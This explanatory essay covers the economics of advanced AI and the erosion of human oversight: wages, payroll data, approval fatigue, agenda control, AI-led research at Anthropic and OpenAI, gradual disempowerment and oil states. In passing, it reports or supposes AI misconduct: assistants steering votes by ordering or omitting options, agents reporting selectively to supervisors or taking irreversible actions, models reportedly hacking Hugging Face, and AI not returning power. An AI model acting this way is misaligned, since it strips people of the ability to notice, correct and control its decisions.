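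*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would keep the jobs of setting aims, checking results and taking legal responsibility. AI agents may produce far more work than anyone can verify, and unverified work can be worthless or do damage that shows up later. Mathematicians already do more checking than they used to, but if an AI system becomes a better judge of AI work than a person is, machines could take over checking too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices (large tables of numbers) at great speed while humans decide which matrix to invert. That describes present computers well, but AI developers are also trying to automate the choice of problems.

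### When the buyer wants a human

Work that buyers want a human to do, even when a machine could do it, is a better candidate for a permanent weak link. Restrepo doubts that much of it exists. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best therapists in the world, was available at any hour, never tired and knew the patient perfectly, and whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. He thinks enough computing power can make up for that lack.

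He is persuasive about the child, but less so about activities like chess, where people are paying partly for the person. A robot at a funeral would not be a friend of the family, however much computing power it had. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include professional sport, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Whether people keep doing the last two may depend on what machines can do, but professional sport is a human job by definition.

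A preference for humans is not enough by itself to keep wages up. If a customer will pay twice as much for a human carer as for a machine, and the machine costs $1 an hour, the carer earns $2 an hour. Her pay holds up only if people will spend more on human company as they grow richer, however cheap the machine gets.

Even a modest preference for human-made services could plausibly make workers richer than they are now, but only a very strong one would keep labour's share of the economy as large as it is today. Suppose an economy grows from 100, of which 60 goes to wages, to 10,000. If people then spend 5% of their income on things they want only from other people, that spending comes to 500. This is more than eight times the old wage bill, but only 5% of the economy. To restore labour's original 60% share, people would have to spend 6,000 on one another's services.

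Ratings of AI art don't measure the true percentage, and the money might reach few workers. Millions of people can watch the same chess champion, but a carer can sit with only one patient at a time, so a given amount spent on care supports far more jobs than the same amount spent on watching stars. Demand for human work also depends on who has the income. If a thousand very rich households owned nearly everything, they could still eat only a limited number of dinners, and the demand for waiters would depend on how many those households wanted.

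### Living from ownership

Once wages are a tiny part of income, a person's standard of living depends on what she owns and what others transfer to her. Suppose 100 people live in the economy that produces 10,000 and pays 60 in wages. Each earns 0.6 from work. If they own the machines equally, each also receives 99.4. If ten of them own all the machines, those ten receive 994 each on top of their wages, and the other ninety live on 0.6 each.

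A tax of 1% on the owners' machine income would raise 99.4. Splitting that among the other ninety would give them about 1.1 each, nearly tripling their incomes, and the owners would barely notice the loss. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends something similar, giving workers who lose out "a small sliver" of the extra output. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

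Even if the two arrangements paid people the same amount, someone who owned part of the machines would have a legal claim to the income, while someone who received a payment would rely on the government to keep making it. Workers today can also put pressure on a government by going on strike, but in the economy of 10,000 a strike would achieve little. By these sums, providing for people generously would cost little, but whether anyone could compel it depends on whether ownership and votes still carry political influence.

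### What payroll records show in 2026

Little of this has happened yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, and finds no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

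People at the start of their careers did worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and they did not cut base pay. In the illustrator example, a cheaper machine lowers her wage, but these employers seem to have left posts unfilled instead.

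The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from years on the job.

Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that it kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. It does shrink when they account for how much education each occupation requires, which could mean either that AI isn't the cause or that AI mainly affects educated work. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The sample contains too many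 large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in both the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. That seems right, though it is hard to explain through interest rates why the jobs that lost young workers match the tasks people hand over to Claude.

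If AI is responsible, firms may be saving money now by not training the staff they will need later. The experienced workers whose jobs look safest learned their skills by doing the junior work that firms are now giving to machines. A firm that hires no juniors will run short of experienced workers in twenty years, and will then have to pay a great deal for the few who remain or find a machine that can replace them too.

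## Who decides when people approve what AI proposes?

People who approve what AI proposes make the decision only if they can notice a bad result, reverse it and replace the system that produced it. Without those abilities, their approval is a formality, even if the law or their employer gives them the final say. Many workers now face this problem because they have to check the work they hand to AI agents. The problem would matter more in an economy that no longer needed human work, where people's living standards would depend on decisions about ownership and public payments.

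### Counting the people who can settle a question

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, proposed a way to measure how much of a group's power to decide still belongs to people. They used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

Suppose a bank has a five-person loan committee that votes by majority. Any three members who agree form a *decisive coalition*, a group that can settle the matter whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The committee has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to pick three people from five. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

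The bank might let software settle all ordinary loans and send the committee only the disputed ones. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. The committee still meets and votes, but no group of people can decide an ordinary loan any more.

The bank might instead keep the committee's powers and give some of its seats to AI systems, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. Replacing one person with an AI system reduces the number of all-human trios that can approve a loan from ten to four. A second replacement leaves one, and a third leaves none. The third replacement removes only one trio, compared with six for the first, but after it the two remaining people can't approve a loan without an AI system's vote, while the three AI systems can approve one without theirs.

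Few committees give software a formal vote. But a member who always votes as her AI assistant suggests has in effect given it her vote, and the minutes would not show this.

In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nobody outside that coalition can affect anything, and nothing happens unless all its members agree. This structure can be harmless. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, but it decides a single verdict and then disbands. A human dictator would also fit the description, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

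In principle, the end state need not be permanent, because the coalition could vote to give its power back. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might last. AI systems in control might not return power to people, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation, set separately for areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure.

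### How the order of votes can pick the winner

AI can also determine a result when every member of the group is human and every vote counts. *Agenda control* is power over an outcome through choosing which options others see, or in what order. Suppose three councillors have money for one project, and they rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
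| Ines | Library | Clinic | Pool |
| Tom | Clinic | Pool | Library |
| Farah | Pool | Library | Clinic |

The library would beat the clinic by two votes to one, because Ines and Farah prefer it. The clinic would beat the pool with the votes of Ines and Tom, and the pool would beat the library with the votes of Tom and Farah. Each project would lose to one of the others, so the council has no favourite.

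The council votes on two projects first and then puts the winner against the third. The clinic beats the pool, the pool beats the library, and the library beats the clinic, so the winner of the first vote always loses the second. The project that enters last therefore always wins, and an AI assistant that sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

The councillors could try to counter the agenda by voting strategically. If the first vote is between the clinic and the pool, Tom can see that his favourite, the clinic, would then lose to the library, which he likes least. He could vote for the pool instead, which would then beat the library. But the order of votes would still have determined the winner. An assistant that predicted Tom's move could choose a different order and get the library anyway.

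Changing the order works here only because every project would lose to some other project in a head-to-head vote. A project that would beat each of the others would win in any order, as long as people voted for what they preferred. Leaving it off the list would still defeat it, and this is probably the more common danger. A manager who asks an AI system to cut 200 job applications to five can choose freely among the five, but she will never learn that she would have preferred the applicant the system ranked sixth. Boudreaux says people wouldn't know about the options AI excludes, because they "are just not there anymore".

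Human clerks and committee chairs have always influenced decisions by choosing which options to put forward. But a council usually knows its clerk and can ask what he left out and why. If thousands of councils used the same AI assistant, they might all miss the same kind of project, and none could discover the omission by comparing its list with a neighbour's. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if the assistant underestimated the value of clinics.

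Counting the humans on the council would not reveal any of this, since all three members are human both before and after the council starts using the assistant. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that tests of AI systems also measure whether the systems influence which options people see. The manager could do a simple version of this by reading twenty of the rejected applications, chosen at random.

### What a falling rate of disagreement means

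Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. He cares most about trends, because each handover of decisions to AI may be sensible even if together they leave no human really deciding anything.

How often a reviewer overrides an AI system is hard to interpret by itself. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer may override it less often because there are fewer errors to catch, or because they have stopped reading the proposals. One way to tell which is to plant known errors among the proposals and see how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this along with several other checks, because they think approving agents' work damages the abilities reviewers need to do it.

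### How approving wears people down

Companies and governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises an automated system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interpret and override their outputs, and to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do without establishing whether anyone could do it.

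An agent may take dozens of steps and produce a record of its plans, reasoning, tool use and messages to other agents faster than a person can read it. The user is responsible for stopping the agent but also wants it to keep going, because they have a task to finish. Repeated requests for permission produce what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "yes" but stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

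People then look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when the company needs a human reviewer.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the current situation. She has to take over only when something unusual happens, and by then she is poorly prepared to do so. AI may add to the problem because beginners might never learn the skill at all. If companies hired fewer juniors, even fewer people would be able to judge an agent's work.

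Poor approvals could also affect the AI systems, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and it could happen without anyone trying to deceive the reviewer.

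Their paper makes an argument but reports no new experiment, and its slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence. Some of the research they cite concerns people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and some consists of developers' own accounts of being bored. Neither shows what happens to someone who supervises agents for years. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of workplace agents, has a similar limitation. Workers stop questioning or checking what an agent produces in 17% of its scenarios, but that share does not measure how often this happens at work.

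People might also adapt by learning when to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Pilots and nuclear plant operators also supervise machines that rarely fail, and their employers make them practise for emergencies.

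Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who oversee AI. Reviewers would regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and move between tasks. They would also write down their own view before seeing the agent's, which Boudreaux says he already does because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the agent proposes. Companies would ask for approval only when an action needs human judgment, and would not ask people to approve work they benefit from. Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long each reviewer spends on a decision is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

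### When people ask a chatbot what to do

Outside work, many people hand decisions to AI without anyone asking them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors came from the University of Toronto and ACS, a research group.

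They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For instance, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it than she really does. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but send the planners a chatbot-written comment that doesn't express her view.

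The researchers usually couldn't observe a person's values or what she did after the conversation, so they measured *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that the conversation created an opening for it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For handing over actions, a mild case would be asking the chatbot whether to send a message now, and a severe case would be letting it make many decisions in different parts of one's life.

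Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

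In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait, and people appeared to send the messages with little or no change. They had the final say, since no message went out until they sent it. Some people who sent such messages later told Claude they regretted it, in words such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. They consider that a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

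Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whatever the type of disempowerment. The share was well below average when people had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments and there were signs of harm, often including regret. But it was above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A thumbs up was therefore a poor guide to whether Claude had served the user well.

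These ratings fit the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but another experiment by Sharma and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Developers often train a chatbot with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used a standard Anthropic preference model to pick the best. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model did not favor such replies as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

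The rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The conversations came from a single chatbot, and the researchers looked at each one in isolation. Among conversations that users rated, cases of moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect a change in the models, in the people who used them or in which users left ratings.

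### Delegation and abdication

Relying on someone else's judgment is a normal part of making decisions. A government minister need not draft the laws she proposes, and would probably draft them badly. Patients follow doctors' advice about drugs they could not evaluate themselves. Sharma and colleagues say that neither deferring to others nor losing a skill is necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where he wants to go using satellite navigation.

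Good advice can also increase a person's agency. Boudreaux says AI has increased his own in many ways by letting him write apps and build simulations he never thought he could make. A patient who understands her options after talking to a chatbot may be able to refuse an operation she would otherwise have accepted out of confusion.

Evidence from programming suggests that people often delegate the work but still decide its purpose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude for each instruction, so they delegated more of the labour while still directing it.

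The line between what to do and how to do it is not always clear. An agent asked to build a booking form may design it to collect customers' dates of birth as well. The agent has then made a choice about their privacy, although it looks like a technical detail. Whether the person who asked for the form is still in charge depends on whether she would find out and could do anything about it.

The minister and the British monarch both sign papers that other people wrote, but the monarchy has given up the decision, while the minister has delegated only the drafting. She can usually learn that a law is failing, because voters complain, courts rule against it and journalists investigate. She can then ask Parliament to amend it and take advice from someone else next time. The monarch, who gives formal assent to every act of Parliament, may notice the same failures but by convention can't act on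 them.

To notice a bad result, a person needs some source of information besides the delegate. The sailor can see that he has arrived at the wrong harbour, but the manager who reads only the five applications on her shortlist has no such source. The person must also notice in time, which is harder for a pension plan that will pay out in thirty years than for a restaurant recommendation.

A patient can't reverse an operation, and nobody can take back a break-up message once the other person has read it. People have to check such decisions before they act, for example by getting a second opinion. An AI agent can make an ordinary task irreversible without warning, since it may delete files or make payments along the way.

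The owner of the automated freight company can replace the AI agents she delegates to only if she has an alternative that works, and she might not. Switching to another supplier wouldn't help her much if its agents used the same underlying model and made the same mistakes.

These abilities come in degrees, and a person can have them for one decision but not for another. They explain why the same behaviour can be sensible in one person and careless in another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that experienced users of Claude Code increasingly let it run without approving each step. A programmer who has good tests and a saved copy of her work may lose nothing by this. But if she has stopped looking because the approval requests bored her, she has much less control, even though her settings are the same.

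### Who leads research at Anthropic and OpenAI?

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own research they delegate to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use without any human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

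OpenAI reported in the same month that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. According to Fortune (2026), the company stressed that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

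The two companies' claims are compatible because Anthropic's index mainly measures how much of the research work people do, while OpenAI's statement is about who directs it. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks at Anthropic even if people chose all of them, and OpenAI's researchers could set every priority while agents did most of the work.

Both companies were reporting on themselves, and both have an interest in seeming advanced and under control. Anthropic based its index on internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders can't normally see. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models in the company's February risk report, saying the sample was too small and the questions were not specific enough. That criticism does not apply directly to the September index, but it is a reason to want an outside check. OpenAI gave no comparable measure of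 how people set its priorities.

Even if people choose the priorities, they rely partly on results that agents produced and summarised. An agent that ran fifty experiments and reported the five most promising would have some control over what its supervisors considered next. The supervisors could limit that control by rerunning some of the other forty-five, but checking takes time. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world*.

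People can inspect only a small part of the work done by Anthropic's AI agents, according to the company's monitoring figures. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined records of the work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 a week reached a person, so automated systems chose which cases people saw. Some selection is unavoidable because no staff could read everything, but people would notice a problem only if the automated systems had recognised it first or it had visible effects elsewhere.

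The companies have shown that they can still stop some of the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause could prevent further attacks but could not undo the first one. Ghaffary also reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. If that access includes the monitoring records, the evaluators could read a random sample of the records that no one at the company has seen.

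## Could humanity lose influence without a takeover?

Humanity could lose most of its influence without any AI system seizing power, if institutions stopped needing people before people had another way to secure their position. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis holds that this would happen step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. People would lose control of the institutions that make most decisions, not just of a single decision, as when someone approves an agent's work without reading it. The argument is more convincing about the economy than about politics, because nobody knows how much of people's political influence depends on being needed.

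### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because the systems can't run without people. An employer must offer conditions workers will accept, and a government that lives on taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers healthy and educated. A ruler who wants to disperse a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. In Petrograd in 1917, many soldiers joined the crowds instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

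People easily overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it. AI could remove it by doing the work of employees, officials, soldiers and artists. Open influence would then weaken too. Companies make what people want because people do most of the buying. If AI-run firms did most of the buying, producers would respond more to the demand for chips and electricity.

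Humanity could lose influence even if nobody wants that, because competition rewards those who replace people with AI. If AI managers decide faster and cost less, a firm that keeps its human managers loses customers, and a country that keeps its human officials may fall behind its rivals. Some incentives already work against people. For example, an app may earn more by keeping its users awake at night. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow such incentives more effectively than people do.

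If people lost influence over the economy, culture or the state, they would be more likely to lose it over the other two. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, and those laws would make them richer. They could also pay for films and news that make opposition to automation look foolish. People now often use one institution to restrain another, as when voters get a government to regulate an industry or journalists expose a minister. If the economy, culture and the state all depended less on people, people would be less able to use one to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

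Pensioners are a difficult case for this argument. Most of them no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to offend them. Their votes seem to be enough to give them influence. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and who love their parents, and the state still depends on those workers. Their example shows that people can keep influence after they stop being needed individually, but it can't show what would happen if nobody were needed.

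### From wage taxes to a state that can ignore its citizens

The argument is easiest to assess by looking at government revenue. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while wages stay at 60. If the government takes 40% of all income, it raises 40 at the start, including 24 from wages. If every worker then refused to pay tax, it would lose 60% of its revenue and could hardly function.

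At the end, the same tax rate raises 4,000, of which wages still contribute 24. If every worker refused to pay, the government would lose 0.6% of its revenue.

It could not restore the old balance by taxing wages more heavily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of output:

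*w* / (1 + *εw*).

Here *w* is labour's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If *ε* is one half, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 0.6% when labour's share is 0.6%. Taxing what people buy wouldn't make the state depend on them again either, because people who lived on a public payment would pay the tax with money the government had given them.

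The government therefore has to tax AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a provider that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe ten cents in tax. The tax would apply only to use by final customers, so a company that used AI to make something else would not pay it. Each country would tax the tokens used there, so countries without their own AI companies would still get some revenue.

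A token tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it would also complete the government's move from depending on workers to depending on machines. Governments now recover part of a school's cost when its pupils grow up and pay tax. In the new economy, the school would be only an expense, while a power station for a data centre would pay for itself. A finance minister might still choose the school over the power station, but she would have less reason to, and she would worry more about an AI company threatening to leave than about a teachers' strike. Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

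AI would take over the work of officials, police and soldiers, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. Citizens could still vote, sue and demonstrate, but a government that ignored them would risk much less than it does today. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues don't regard redistribution as a full solution. Public payments would support people who had lost their wages, but would also make them wholly dependent on a state that relied on them less and less.

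The first part of this argument is arithmetic, and it holds if wages become a tiny share of income and the government taxes the income that replaces them. The later part is the political claim that governments that don't need their citizens' money or work will neglect them. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of that claim.

### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from something like oil rather than from taxes. Many think that this wealth makes such countries worse governed, which they call the "resource curse". In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. He also found some evidence that oil lets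 governments buy off opposition with low taxes and generous spending, and that it pays for stronger security forces.

Countries that depend on oil may have been badly governed to begin with, though. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to rule this out in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the same data showed a resource curse after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the money, and the same may be true of AI.

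Norway is the standard exception to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The government saves its oil revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only the expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year, which pays for roughly a quarter of the budget. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay substantial taxes, so their government has always needed them. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall, which is encouraging for democracies that may soon tax AI. It doesn't show that those institutions would survive if citizens' work became unnecessary.

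The Gulf monarchies come closer to that situation. Saudi Arabia and Oman are rich countries whose governments give citizens public jobs and subsidies but little say in how they are ruled. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered mass poverty, but the description doesn't fit the other two. The Saudi king did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear their anger in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, and he announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs.

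Oil pays for nearly everything in Kuwait, yet the country has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and its members have often questioned ministers harshly. The emir dissolved that parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. Being needed helps people only if they can threaten to withhold what others need. Foreign workers make up close to nine-tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and those economies would stop without them, but they have very little political influence.

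Oil also differs from AI in ways that make the comparison too optimistic. Oil money can pay for an army but can't replace the soldiers, so an oil-rich ruler still needs thousands of people to obey him. AI might do much of their work and could also write the propaganda. An oil state's citizens can seek allies or a new home abroad, whereas AI could reduce the need for people in most countries at once. The comparison may be too pessimistic in another respect, because many oil states had no experience of democracy before the money arrived. Several of the countries most likely to collect large revenues from AI have had elections, courts and independent newspapers for generations.

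### If every AI system were loyal to its user

Many safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their users want. If they succeeded, each citizen could have an AI delegate that read every proposed law, worked out how it would affect her and told her how her representative had voted. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates, which might keep up with AI-run institutions when people can't.

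But a delegate can bargain only with what its user has. A tenant's delegate may argue as well as her landlord's, but if a data centre developer will pay ten times as much for the land, arguing well won't save her home. People's delegates would also differ in number and quality, and richer people would probably have better ones.

Loyal AI systems might even speed up this loss of influence. Suppose the owners of two rival shipping companies would both like to keep their human managers. Either owner would lose customers if only she kept them, so each owner's loyal AI system advises her to replace them with AI. The advice is sound for each owner, but both end up with companies they no longer understand. Loyal systems could also help the owners avoid this by negotiating an agreement to keep human managers and checking that both complied. That would be much harder with hundreds of companies in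 dozens of countries. Loyal AI would therefore reduce the risk mainly if people used it to act together rather than only to compete.

### Would votes and property rights last?

People could also remain in charge as voters and owners after machines take over the work. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that ownership would be enough, and compares humanity to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, which should have put them in an ideal position to own the factories and railways as well. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, in many countries peacefully.

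Millidge attributes the landowners' decline partly to changes in what was worth owning. Most of the growth came from new kinds of business, and many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners had little to buy into. Even today an ordinary investor can't buy a share of every start-up. Landowners also knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus, but they had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.

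Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners kept 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of the new value. If the original owners kept half their share each round, they would own less than 1% of the economy after seven rounds. Because the economy would be growing quickly, they could still become much richer, and Millidge expects that most people would.

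The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost ground to other people. For humanity's share to shrink in the same way, AI systems would have to own property and invest it for themselves, which the law doesn't currently allow. Millidge accepts that the danger comes from AI systems that can support themselves and act independently over long periods, and that companies have little direct economic reason to build them. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his essay disagree about whether the aristocracy lost as much as he says. One points out that some noble heirs still live very comfortably, and another replies that nearly all of the old landowning class has gone.

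Millidge's last reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already have much less control over a company than its managers, who know and care more about it than an investor who owns a little of everything. If AI systems managed the companies, the owners might keep their dividends while understanding almost nothing about how the companies were run. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, but a human director who can't understand the business may not help much.

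*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own, so that courts can trace harm to an owner and punish the AI systems by taking money from the company. The paper also predicts that these companies' goals would generally match those of their top AI managers, because managers would share control only with systems that had the same goals, and badly organised companies would fail. Even if the law stopped these companies from committing crimes, it wouldn't necessarily make them serve their owners.

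Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* imagines a government at war that wants its rich citizens' factories. The owners have no army and do no work that anyone needs, so the state takes the factories and the same AI systems keep running them. A government at peace would have less to gain, and voters who owned shares might defend their property rights fiercely, but that protection depends on whether voting still gives people influence over the government.

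Millidge expects political power to last longer than economic power, and welfare states to keep sharing out some of the wealth. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic. In his scenario, elections continue and representatives approve AI recommendations that nobody understands, while crises use up the money and staff needed for long-term planning. In his simulation, people lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. These figures follow from his assumptions and aren't forecasts based on data. He also proposes, more usefully, that constitutions should protect the budgets of institutions that plan ahead.

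No democracy has had a majority of citizens whose work nobody needed, so we can't tell from history whether their votes would still count. The experience of aristocrats is mildly reassuring. They gave up political control partly because other groups demanded the vote and could strike or riot if they didn't get it. AI systems could perhaps apply similar pressure one day, but nobody has to give them a vote.

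### Slow adoption and human supervisors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades and to stay under human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, whose effects were enormous but slow to arrive. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

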